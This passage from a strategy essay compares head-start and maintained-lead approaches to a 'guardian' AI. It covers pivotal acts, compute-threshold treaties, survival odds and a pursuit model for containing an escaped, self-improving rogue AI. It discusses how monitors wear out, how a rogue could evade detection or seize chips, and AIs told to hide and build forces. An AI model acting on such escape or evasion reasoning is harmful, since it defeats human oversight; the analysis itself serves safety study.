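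Pimpale counts an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and a plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The same weapon may therefore give this advantage to one actor but not to another. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to release a germ that kills 99% of humanity, while a democracy would not.

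A leader might also want to wait, since a better guardian could stop rivals and install monitoring faster. Waiting does not shorten the window as long as the time lead stays the same. But once a leader has waited longer than L after its first chance to act, its closest follower can act too. Pimpale expects leaders to take the first workable opportunity, because competitors may catch up and a later opportunity may never come.

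### Pivotal acts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for this kind of use of an early AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website he wrote for, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict so that researchers cannot apply the label to work that might help only a little.

The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck, where the aces are superintelligences, until a red or black ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A joker that permanently keeps every ace from coming up would be enormously significant, though not necessarily good. The head-start view requires an action with a similarly lasting effect.

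Arbital's examples also include a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". Such a delay can still matter a billion years later because of what people do in the meantime. In another example, an AI scans fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. One month of this gives each of them more than 800 years to work out how to build a superintelligence that people can trust. They might fail, as the entry acknowledges, and nobody knows how to scan a person in this way. But if they succeeded, the first guardian would need to hold rivals off only until its successor was ready, so it would not need a permanent lead.

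Arbital's list includes a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case, and the entry doesn't explain why. The reason may be that monitoring holds off a danger without removing it, so the regime makes a difference in a billion years only if it lasts or if people use the time well.

Yudkowsky gave a more drastic example in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. The entry *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's wiki quotes it as "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." GPUs are the processors that most developers use to train and run AI. Melting them would stop every project and remove its main input, and the guardian would not have to know where the projects were. But the factories, chip designs and research would survive, so people could start making GPUs again, and the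 machines would have to stay in place to melt the new ones too. This guardian would not need to improve until somebody found a way to destroy the machines or trained an AI on a different kind of processor.

People look for a single act because it might let them build a safer AI. Arbital's central question about limited AI is whether there is a pivotal act for which an AI that could perform it, but couldn't do certain other things, would be much safer to build. According to the entry, this is not easy to answer because most interesting tasks seem to require general intelligence.

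### The gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a permanent version of this in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes his "gatekeeper" as a superintelligent AI whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. The gatekeeper has only that one rule to enforce, unlike the "benevolent dictator" in another scenario on the list, an AI that openly runs society and enforces strict rules.

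The gatekeeper's goal is to keep every other system below a fixed level, superintelligence. This makes the gatekeeper an almost pure example of the head-start view, because if it succeeds, it can remain the strongest system in the world without improving.

How much the gatekeeper has to interfere depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. If one cheap computer is enough, the gatekeeper will have to supervise nearly everybody who owns one, so even interfering "as little as necessary" will mean interfering a great deal. The scenario also begins after the most difficult part is over. Only one superintelligence exists, so its builders must already have had a long enough lead.

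### Outlasting the founders

Finnveden and colleagues also assume a strong starting position, in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the power to defend itself. They argue that, with AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their example goals, enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, is close to a guardian's task. They claim that such a lasting institution is feasible, and only briefly discuss whether people would want to create one.

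An AI-run world institution might avoid the causes that brought down past governments. Invaders destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war. A world institution would have no foreign enemies, apart from possible aliens. Human rulers die and their successors want different things, whereas an AI system can run indefinitely. Armies and police forces can turn against a government, but not if they consist of AI systems that are reliably loyal to it. Ageing seems to be one of the smaller problems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without it the average dictator would rule for only four years longer. Most of the extra stability would therefore have to come from loyal enforcement and the absence of outside enemies.

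The institution would also have to remember its original purpose. Digital copies make this fairly easy. If each copy of the data has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority vote of three copies gives the wrong answer about 0.03% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 0.001% of the time. The institution could keep copies around the world so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

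Keeping the AI systems loyal is harder, because they have to learn new things, and what they learn may change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. Before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer. It could also keep its systems away from situations that confuse them, even if that meant stopping progress in philosophy or technology. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid, but they are less certain about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. All of this also depends on first getting AI systems to do what their builders intend.

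The paper argues that equally capable AI systems can test one another reliably, because the testers can see through any trick the tested system could think of. An institution that never improves its AI never has to judge a system more capable than the ones it already trusts, so its guardian should be easier to keep loyal. But its systems may not understand what a more capable, hostile AI is doing. The paper concludes that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, "possibly by prohibiting all superior forms of AI". Such a ban is the head-start view's best answer to the objection that a guardian that stops improving will become obsolete, because no more capable AI would be allowed.

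The institution could also begin with only enough stability to last a few decades, use that time to make itself more secure, and repeat the process. If its chance of failure is 2% a year in the first decade and halves in each decade after that, it has about a two in three chance of lasting indefinitely. If the chance of failure stayed at 2% a year, the institution would have only a 13% chance of surviving its first century. The example assumes that the risk falls, but it will rise if attackers improve faster than the institution's defences.

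A company six months ahead of its competitors is very different from an institution that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up. Finnveden and colleagues show at most that a dominant institution could last. They do not settle how a leader would become dominant.

### How large the lead must be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough, because progress may be more continuous than advocates of racing to powerful AI assume. A system at level 30 might have a decisive advantage over one at level 15, but not over one at level 29. In their view, these advocates imagine a level of capability at which a system can defeat everything weaker, including a system one level below it.

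The time lead needed to be 15 levels ahead depends on the pace of progress. If both sides climb one level every four months, the leader needs a five-year lead, which is far longer than any lead since GPT-4. If they climb one level a week, a 15-week lead is enough.

Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, so a country with a much better AI might still take years to manufacture the weapons it designs.

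This objection is stronger against world domination than against prevention, because a guardian has to disable AI projects, which is a smaller task than defeating armies. If the rival is a company or a criminal group and its government cooperates, a modest lead might be enough, because the police can handle most of the enforcement. If the rival is a state project, the guardian faces that state's army and perhaps its nuclear weapons, so prevention without the state's consent is nearly as difficult as domination.

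An intelligence explosion could quickly open a gap of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader would also have to keep control of its own system, and that very fast self-improvement makes this less likely. A project that loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage, however capable the AI is. The same reasoning applies to a guardian, because the rapid growth that would give it a long enough window would also leave its builders less time to check it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of these arguments conclusive.

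Aguirre agrees with the head-start view that reaching powerful AI first is not enough. He thinks an AI race can end in only four ways: the racers agree to stop or are forced to, they destroy one another's capacity to race, they all reach superintelligence at about the same time, or one of them wins and stops the others. He then asks how the winner would stop the others.

He considers four methods and dismisses each in a short footnote. He says that military superiority means war, "explicitly or implicitly", and that cyberattacks would escalate to war. He calls the idea that an AI could persuade the others to stop "magical thinking", and he mocks the idea that the winner could buy out its rivals. He also expects other countries to see the attempt coming and try to obtain or destroy the system first.

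These footnotes are too short to count as arguments, and the one on persuasion seems too dismissive. A leader would not need magical eloquence to persuade its rivals if it could offer them a share of the benefits and credibly promise not to attack them. But the objections to force are serious, and they matter most in a slow takeoff, where the leader has no weapons that its rivals cannot understand.

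### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, thinks a slow takeoff may make prevention so unattractive that nobody attempts it in time. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he assumes that developers build AI that follows its owners' orders. If takeoff is slow, he argues, the first such AI will not be able to melt the world's GPUs. It would have to break into rival projects' software to sabotage them, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it. Herd thinks a government would be more likely to try than a company, but with a greater risk of nuclear escalation.

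If nobody acts, more and more groups will own AI that can improve itself. Herd thinks that sooner or later one of them will tell its AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, grow more intelligent and attack when it is ready. He compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. This version has many players and only one round, so nobody can punish an attacker afterwards. The nuclear powers have survived a similar standoff, but it involves only nine countries.

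A commenter objected that two of Herd's premises conflict, namely that the first to attack wins and that preventing new AI systems is too difficult. If the first attacker wins, it has stopped everyone else, which is a pivotal act, so such an act cannot be so difficult. If preventing new AI systems really is too difficult, the first attacker cannot do it either, and some later AI will displace the winner.

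Herd accepted that the same capabilities would serve both purposes. But he argued that decent people will put off a pivotal act even when it is feasible, because it can still be dangerous and bloody, and will perhaps wait until only something even bloodier would work. Meanwhile, the worst actor may go first. He wrote that a good person does not begin by telling an AI to hide and build a robot army, but somebody with more selfish aims might.

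The reply keeps his warning but changes the argument. In the reply, prevention is possible in a slow takeoff, and the problem is who will be willing to carry it out. A cautious leader and a ruthless one may have the same lead and equally good AI, but the ruthless one decides much faster, and can stop rivals faster if it does not mind killing people. The window may therefore be long enough only for the ruthless leader, whom nobody would want to win.

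The other half of the commenter's objection matters more for the choice between a head start and a permanent lead, and Herd's reply does not answer it. An attacker that cannot prevent new AI systems has won only until the next strong one appears. It then has to stay ahead of every newcomer, as the maintained-lead view says. The head-start view therefore requires the attacker to prevent new rivals as well as win the war.

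Herd also quotes Eli Tyre, who argues that a pivotal act is necessary only if conflict between AI systems would be decided by a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody could develop and use that technology cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold, because attackers will look for such a technology. If the conditions did not hold, many owners of powerful AI could perhaps coexist, and nobody would need to use a head start to stop the rest.

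Another commenter argued that a guardian AI with something like a human conscience might refuse to stop other projects if most people opposed its doing so, because that would mean fighting humanity. If it went ahead anyway, people would no longer regard it as good. The commenter therefore wanted public support before any attempt to stop dangerous projects. With that support, the guardian's operators would also need less time to decide, since much of the argument would already be over.

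After discussing the post with readers, Herd changed his forecast. He came to think the danger is so obvious that the first groups with powerful AI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if the act is risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments, and have their AI enforce the ban with as little force as possible. He hopes they will then use that AI to work out how to build one with good values of its own, and hand control to the new AI. He thinks a handful of governments with one superhuman AI each could also survive for a while, but not indefinitely unless the AIs find ways of cooperating that no human has thought of. He did not know how likely the people in charge are to behave this sensibly.

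## Why prevention wears out, and the case for keeping a lead

On the maintained-lead view, prevention that is set up only once becomes less effective because rivals keep learning. This happens in several ways, and the easiest to calculate is the fall in the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

### Fewer chips every year

Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. A site with that many chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of power.

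But developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so a system of any given ability needs less computation each year. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls each year to a third of the previous year's, it needs 100,000 / 3^t chips after t years. A single chip is enough after ln(100,000) / ln 3 ≈ 10.5 years.

Prevention that relies on finding large sites would fail before then. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report that includes a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year, the dangerous project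 shrinks to 10,000 chips after about two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after a little over six.

Their draft would leave clusters unmonitored if they have no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. In the example, 16 chips become enough for the training run after eight years. A rogue project could not finish much sooner by starting earlier and running its chips for longer. If the original training run takes three months, a three-month run on 16 chips becomes possible in year eight and a two-year run in year six, so both finish at about the same time.

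### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. Other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though one important input comes from only two families of models.

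Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as "quite unreliable". Its main statistical method gives 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a reduction of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how the data are combined. Its author expects about 20 times over the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and gives a best guess of 10.

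The table applies these rates to the example.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Interval | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.8 | 5.0 |
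| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.9 | 3.8 |

None of these numbers deserves much confidence. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and the tests that measure ability go out of date quickly. Small samples can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. The Epoch AI post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but still concludes that "several times a year" is probably right, because different methods agree on it.

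The case for maintaining a lead does not depend on a precise figure. Even if the number of chips required only halves each year, one chip is enough after about 17 years, so a guardian that controls only large data centres is effective for less than a generation.

### Two reasons for caution about the example

The estimates measure how quickly developers can repeat what someone has already achieved. Part of the reduction in computation comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. Developers can't distil a system that doesn't exist yet, so the computation needed for the first dangerous system probably falls more slowly than for the second.

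A guardian weakens this protection because it is itself highly capable. Anyone who could question it at length might use its answers to train another AI, so its operators would have to restrict who can use it, even if most users were harmless.

The other reason is that some improvements save a larger share of the computation in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical algorithm that halves the computation needed in a small run and cuts it a thousandfold in a run ten billion times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation) and 26 times as efficient in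 one of 3 × 10^16.

If most progress works like this, the savings should get smaller as projects shrink, and the last steps down to one chip would take longer than the example assumes. But Scher and colleagues calculate that even 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The larger runs in the LSTM experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of that week's total. A hidden cluster would therefore get most of the large-scale savings, and I would not expect the smaller savings below that scale to add many years to the eight in the example.

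### Chips, copies and monitors

Hardware also accumulates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If thieves took 1% of that quarter's shipments, they would have enough for 1,250 clusters, each equivalent to 16 H100s.

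The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Suppose that today smugglers and secretive governments hold the equivalent of 1,000 H100s and a dangerous system needs 100,000. Better algorithms alone would make the hidden stock sufficient in about four years. If the stock also grows as fast as sales, it would take a little over two. Barnett adds that governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts, so talking about prevention could make it harder.

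A hidden stock is most useful if its owners can train one model across many small sites. Companies and smaller groups still publish research on how to do this. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a lower size limit means inspecting more people, and a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

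Prevention becomes much harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a few chips are enough to run a model that took many thousands to train. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and no known method can prove to a suspicious rival that all of them have been deleted. Barnett wants governments to prevent training because controlling every machine that could run a finished model may be prohibitively difficult. A guardian that missed one training run would have to control those machines instead, and its original measures may be no use for that.

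Monitoring equipment also becomes less effective over time, because chip owners have years to study a monitor that does not change and look for ways to make a forbidden training run look like ordinary use. Barnett points out that suspicion of cheating alone can ruin an agreement between rivals. If nobody trusts the monitors, the last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors check that they stay off.

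All of these processes would speed up if AI systems took over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case in which software can keep improving itself without more chips. Hardware limits would then not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and controls that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient. The decade in the chip example does not apply to this case, because it assumes that research continues at roughly its past speed.

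### Institutions that drift

Support for prevention may also weaken. Barnett expects economies to become dependent on AI and companies to lobby against restraint, and thinks the world might split into more independent powers, which would make it harder for the United States and China to bring everyone else along. Past treaties have weakened in similar ways. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

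Barnett classifies the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Company influence, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement are reversible, but better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Even temporary political drift can therefore do lasting damage. A government that relaxes its controls for three years and then restores them gets its inspectors back, but algorithms published in the meantime remain public. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a dangerous project would then need only 1/27 as much computing power as when the controls lapsed.

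The precautions Finnveden and colleagues suggested might keep an AI guardian's own goals stable, but if people can switch the guardian off or rewrite its instructions, it can only be as steady as those people are. A guardian that nobody can switch off would avoid this problem, but few people would agree to build one before they were sure of its goals.

### Survival odds

In a 2014 talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, the philosopher Daniel Dewey argued that accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses of a very powerful AI, even if any one use is unlikely to cause it. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, extends the argument to AI projects. If each project carries some risk of a fast takeoff that destroys humanity, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

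For example, if every project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the world starts ten projects a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^100, or 37%. If falling costs double the number of new projects every year, the chance of surviving falls to 49% after three years and 22% after four.

The general formula uses the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that containment fails, given that it has held so far. The probability that containment still holds at time T is

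S = exp(−∫h dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

The table shows S for four invented hazard rates, all of which start at 1% a year.

| Hazard rate | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| Doubles every decade | 87% | 36% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Falls to 1/2 after 10 years, 1/3 after 20, 1/4 after 30 and so on | 93% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
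| Halves every decade | 93% | 88% | 87% | 87% |

If the hazard halves every decade, its integral never exceeds 0.144, so the chance of survival never falls below about 87%. The hazard in the third row also falls towards zero, but so slowly that its integral grows without limit, and the chance of survival is about 32% after a million years. The head-start view therefore holds only if the hazard falls fast enough for its integral over all future years to be finite. If the decay described above is real and nobody counters it, the second row is closer to the truth.

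Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination; a "sovereign AI", which acts on its own judgment in the world; a project whose members use AI to gain the power they need; and a decisive advantage from some other technology. The second and third correspond to two kinds of guardian, one where the AI makes the decisions and one where its operators do. He thinks any strategy has to survive government involvement, such as nationalisation or restrictions, and cope with many projects being unable or unwilling to devote the resources needed to control their AI robustly. It also has to allow for the difficulty of solving that control problem as well as building the AI.

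In the talk a year earlier, Dewey thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan and carry out. He suggested making the people who would face the problem better informed, better coordinated and more technically prepared.

### What a lead adds

Suppose a guardian runs on a million chips and a hidden rival has 16, giving the guardian 62,500 times as much computing power. If the guardian never updates its software and the rival's becomes three times as efficient every year, the rival's chips can do as much as the guardian's after about ten years. If the guardian adopts each improvement as it appears, the ratio stays at 62,500. Even if the rival secretly made as big an advance as the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, the guardian would still be ahead by a factor of about 8,700.

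The best argument for keeping a lead is that a guardian with far more hardware can preserve most of its advantage just by copying what others discover. It would also spot new methods of attack earlier, and could redesign its monitors when the old ones stopped working. But nobody knows how an advantage in computing power would translate into the ability to find a hidden project.

A lead matters less where attack is much easier than defence. Scher and colleagues think this may be true of biological weapons, and expect AI to make other such cases possible. Even where defence eventually gains the advantage, as with software, they expect a dangerous period when attackers can use new AI before defenders have repaired every important system. Against such attacks, the guardian has to find the rogue before it acts, because even being 62,500 times stronger would not help afterwards.

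Dewey's arithmetic also applies to a guardian that maintains its lead. If its advantage stays constant, the annual risk that containment fails probably stays roughly constant too. At 0.1% a year, containment has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Each upgrade to the guardian also carries some risk. For lasting safety, the guardian would have to keep reducing the risk, or keep it low until people found a way to end the period of risk.

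### Freezing the research

The head-start view may already need a ban on more capable AI, and its defenders can extend that ban to research on better algorithms and chips. The threshold would then stop falling, and the guardian's software could stay as it is.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what this would involve, although people and governments would enforce it rather than a guardian AI. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as chips. First, ordinary progress would shrink the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch by two-thirds each year, until they had to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. Second, a sudden discovery could have the same effect without warning. Third, a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's.

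The draft would set up a coalition led by the United States and China and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Several leading models of 2025 used more than that, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities.

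The research ban covers four subjects:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods of training across scattered sites that would escape monitoring
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Countries could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

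Such a ban could be useful even if it were imperfect. In the chip example, with a threefold yearly improvement, 16 chips are enough after eight years. If the ban held improvement to 10% a year, reaching that point would take about 92 years. The ban's weak point is sudden discoveries, since one as valuable as the transformer would cut about 21 years from that time. To deal with such discoveries, the draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to the change.

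Some evidence suggests that limiting chips would slow research even without a ban. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, many of the measured gains may come from using a few good algorithms in ever larger training runs, and the computation behind notable models has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. If that is right, researchers limited to 16 chips would struggle to make the discoveries that threaten the agreement.

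I would not rely on this heavily, because the LSTM comparison extrapolates from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. The Epoch AI review of software progress also notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and gives better data as the more likely explanation. A ban on algorithms would have to cover data as well, and the draft does regulate methods of selecting and generating data.

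### What a freeze would require and cost

A freeze has to cover nearly the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years.

Inspectors would have to know what researchers are doing. The draft proposes interviews, checks on where former AI researchers work, and resident auditors in some organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. At the price Finnveden and colleagues calculated for round-the-clock monitoring by AI in 2022, watching the 5,000 would cost about $440 million a year and watching the 70,000 about $6 billion. The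 bigger obstacles are that most people would object to being watched in this way, and that a small group pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might not be on any list.

The coalition would also need to be willing to use force. The draft lets coalition members sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort, whether or not that country has signed. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

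Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of the drawbacks of an agreement. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They think the risk of tyranny is greater without an agreement, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might answer to nobody. They also decided against destroying existing chips. If the chips were destroyed, a country that broke the agreement could need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the useful things they do with today's AI. Keeping the chips leaves less warning time.

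As of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign such an agreement. The authors also warn that delay makes an agreement harder. In August 2025, they judged that just running existing AI systems would not obviously contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Barnett wrote that AI companies are racing to automate AI research. If they succeed, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less.

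The draft aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, but a guardian able to enforce a worldwide freeze would probably be well past that point. Its builders would have to train it before the freeze began or obtain an exemption. Once it existed, enforcing the freeze would mean protecting its weights as well as keeping others from training their own systems.

The freeze is meant to be temporary. Its proponents would lift it when, for example, researchers had spent years solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and they think this may take decades. If the freeze had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 26% chance of failing within 30 years.

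How the freeze ends also matters. The missile treaty lasted 32 years. If an AI agreement held improvement to 10% a year and collapsed after 32 years, a dangerous system would still need about 4,700 chips at that point. If improvement then returned to its old pace of threefold a year, 16 chips would be enough about five years later.

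## Containing a rogue AI that improves itself

A system may escape despite controls on chips and research, and may then hide and make itself more capable. On the head-start view, the guardian has stopped improving and has to catch the rogue with the abilities it already has, though its earlier controls may help by slowing the rogue or making it easier to notice. On the maintained-lead view, the guardian keeps improving so that the rogue stays weaker until somebody finds it. Either way, the lead the guardian needs depends on how long it takes to find the rogue and shut it down.

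### The pursuit model

Suppose the rogue escapes with a fraction f of the guardian's capability. It then doubles its capability every a months, while the guardian doubles its own every b months. The rogue reaches parity after T months, where

T = log2(1/f) / (1/a − 1/b)

The top of the fraction is the number of doublings by which the guardian is ahead, and the bottom is the number of doublings the rogue gains on it each month. If the guardian doubles at least as fast as the rogue, the rogue never catches up. Containment succeeds if

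detection time + response time < T

For example, a rogue AI that starts with 1/64 of the guardian's capability is six doublings behind. If its capability doubles every month and the guardian has stopped improving, it catches up after six months. If the guardian's capability doubles every four months, the rogue closes the gap by only three-quarters of a doubling a month and catches up after eight months.

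If the rogue can do irreparable harm before parity, at a fraction h of the guardian's capability, the guardian must contain it before it reaches h. The deadline is then log2(h/f) / (1/a − 1/b). If h is one-eighth, the rogue in the example has only three doublings to make up, which halves each deadline.

| Guardian doubles every | Months until parity | Months until the rogue has one-eighth of the guardian's capability |
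|---|---|---|
| Never (static) | 6 | 3 |
| 4 months | 8 | 4 |
| 2 months | 12 | 6 |
| 6 weeks | 18 | 9 |
| 1 month | Never | Never |

The last column assumes that the danger depends on the rogue's capability relative to the guardian's at that moment. This may be true of break-ins, which a more capable guardian can notice and block. But if a system above some fixed level can design a weapon that nobody can defend against, the guardian's later growth does not raise that level. If the level is one-eighth of the guardian's capability on the day of the escape, the rogue reaches it after three months in every row. The guardian's growth can then help only by letting it find the rogue sooner.

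### Detection and growth

If the guardian's capability grows at rate a and the rogue's at a faster rate b, the guardian's deadline is 1 / (1 − a/b) times as long as it would be if the guardian didn't improve. A guardian that takes four times as long to double as the rogue has a third more time, and one that takes twice as long to double has twice the time. Improving therefore gains little time for a guardian that improves much more slowly than the rogue, but a lot for one that almost keeps pace.

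Finding the rogue a month sooner always saves a month. In the example with the one-eighth threshold, a guardian that doubles every four months gets four months instead of three, and becomes twice as capable in that time. Its operators could gain the same extra month without improving the guardian by cutting a month from detection or response, which would be much safer if they could do it.

A much larger head start also adds relatively little time. If the rogue starts with about a thousandth of a static guardian's capability, it reaches one-eighth of that capability after seven months instead of three. If it starts with about a millionth, it needs 17 months. No finite head start protects a static guardian from a rogue that it never finds, unless something else stops the rogue's growth.

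The guardian may be unable to detect a rogue below a certain capability, for example because the rogue isn't yet using enough chips to attract attention. Suppose the guardian can detect any rogue with at least 1/32 of its own capability, and the harm threshold is 1/8. A rogue that doubles its capability every month then leaves the guardian two months to respond, and one that doubles every week leaves two weeks. Each time better monitoring halves the capability at which a rogue can be detected, the guardian gains one more of the rogue's doubling times. Better monitoring might come from more sensors or inspectors, so the guardian would not necessarily have to become more capable in general.

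### Where the model is too simple

A rogue may grow in jumps. Take the guardian with a million chips and the rogue with 16 from the earlier example, and assume that capability is proportional to computing power. If the rogue doubles every month, it needs 16 months to reach parity with a static guardian. If it takes over 10,000 chips on the first day, it needs less than seven. That one theft brings parity forward by more than nine months, which is longer than the delay the guardian would gain in the table by doubling every four months. Protecting data centres, including those unconnected to AI research, may therefore help more than making the guardian grow faster.

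A rogue AI that uses fewer chips is harder to find but probably grows more slowly. If it doubles every three months instead of every month, it needs nine months instead of three to reach the one-eighth threshold. Using fewer chips then helps the rogue only if the guardian needs roughly three times as long to find and stop it.

The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes a month and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the rogue makes three doublings in 1.75 months and six in just under two. The guardian then has hardly any time between the rogue becoming dangerous and reaching parity. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, three doublings take 4.75 months and six take about 21.

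A one-month doubling time is already fast. Eth and Davidson estimated one to two months for software progress after AI systems had automated research, presumably with a leading AI company's resources. A rogue with a few stolen chips would probably be slower. If it improved only at the older rate of threefold a year, three doublings would take almost two years.

A ceiling on capability would stop the rogue from overtaking the guardian, but not from becoming dangerous. Suppose the guardian is already at the ceiling and the rogue's growth slows smoothly as it approaches. In the example, the rogue reaches half of the guardian's capability after six months, instead of five without a ceiling, but it reaches one-eighth after 3.2 months instead of three.

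### Whether a rogue would improve itself

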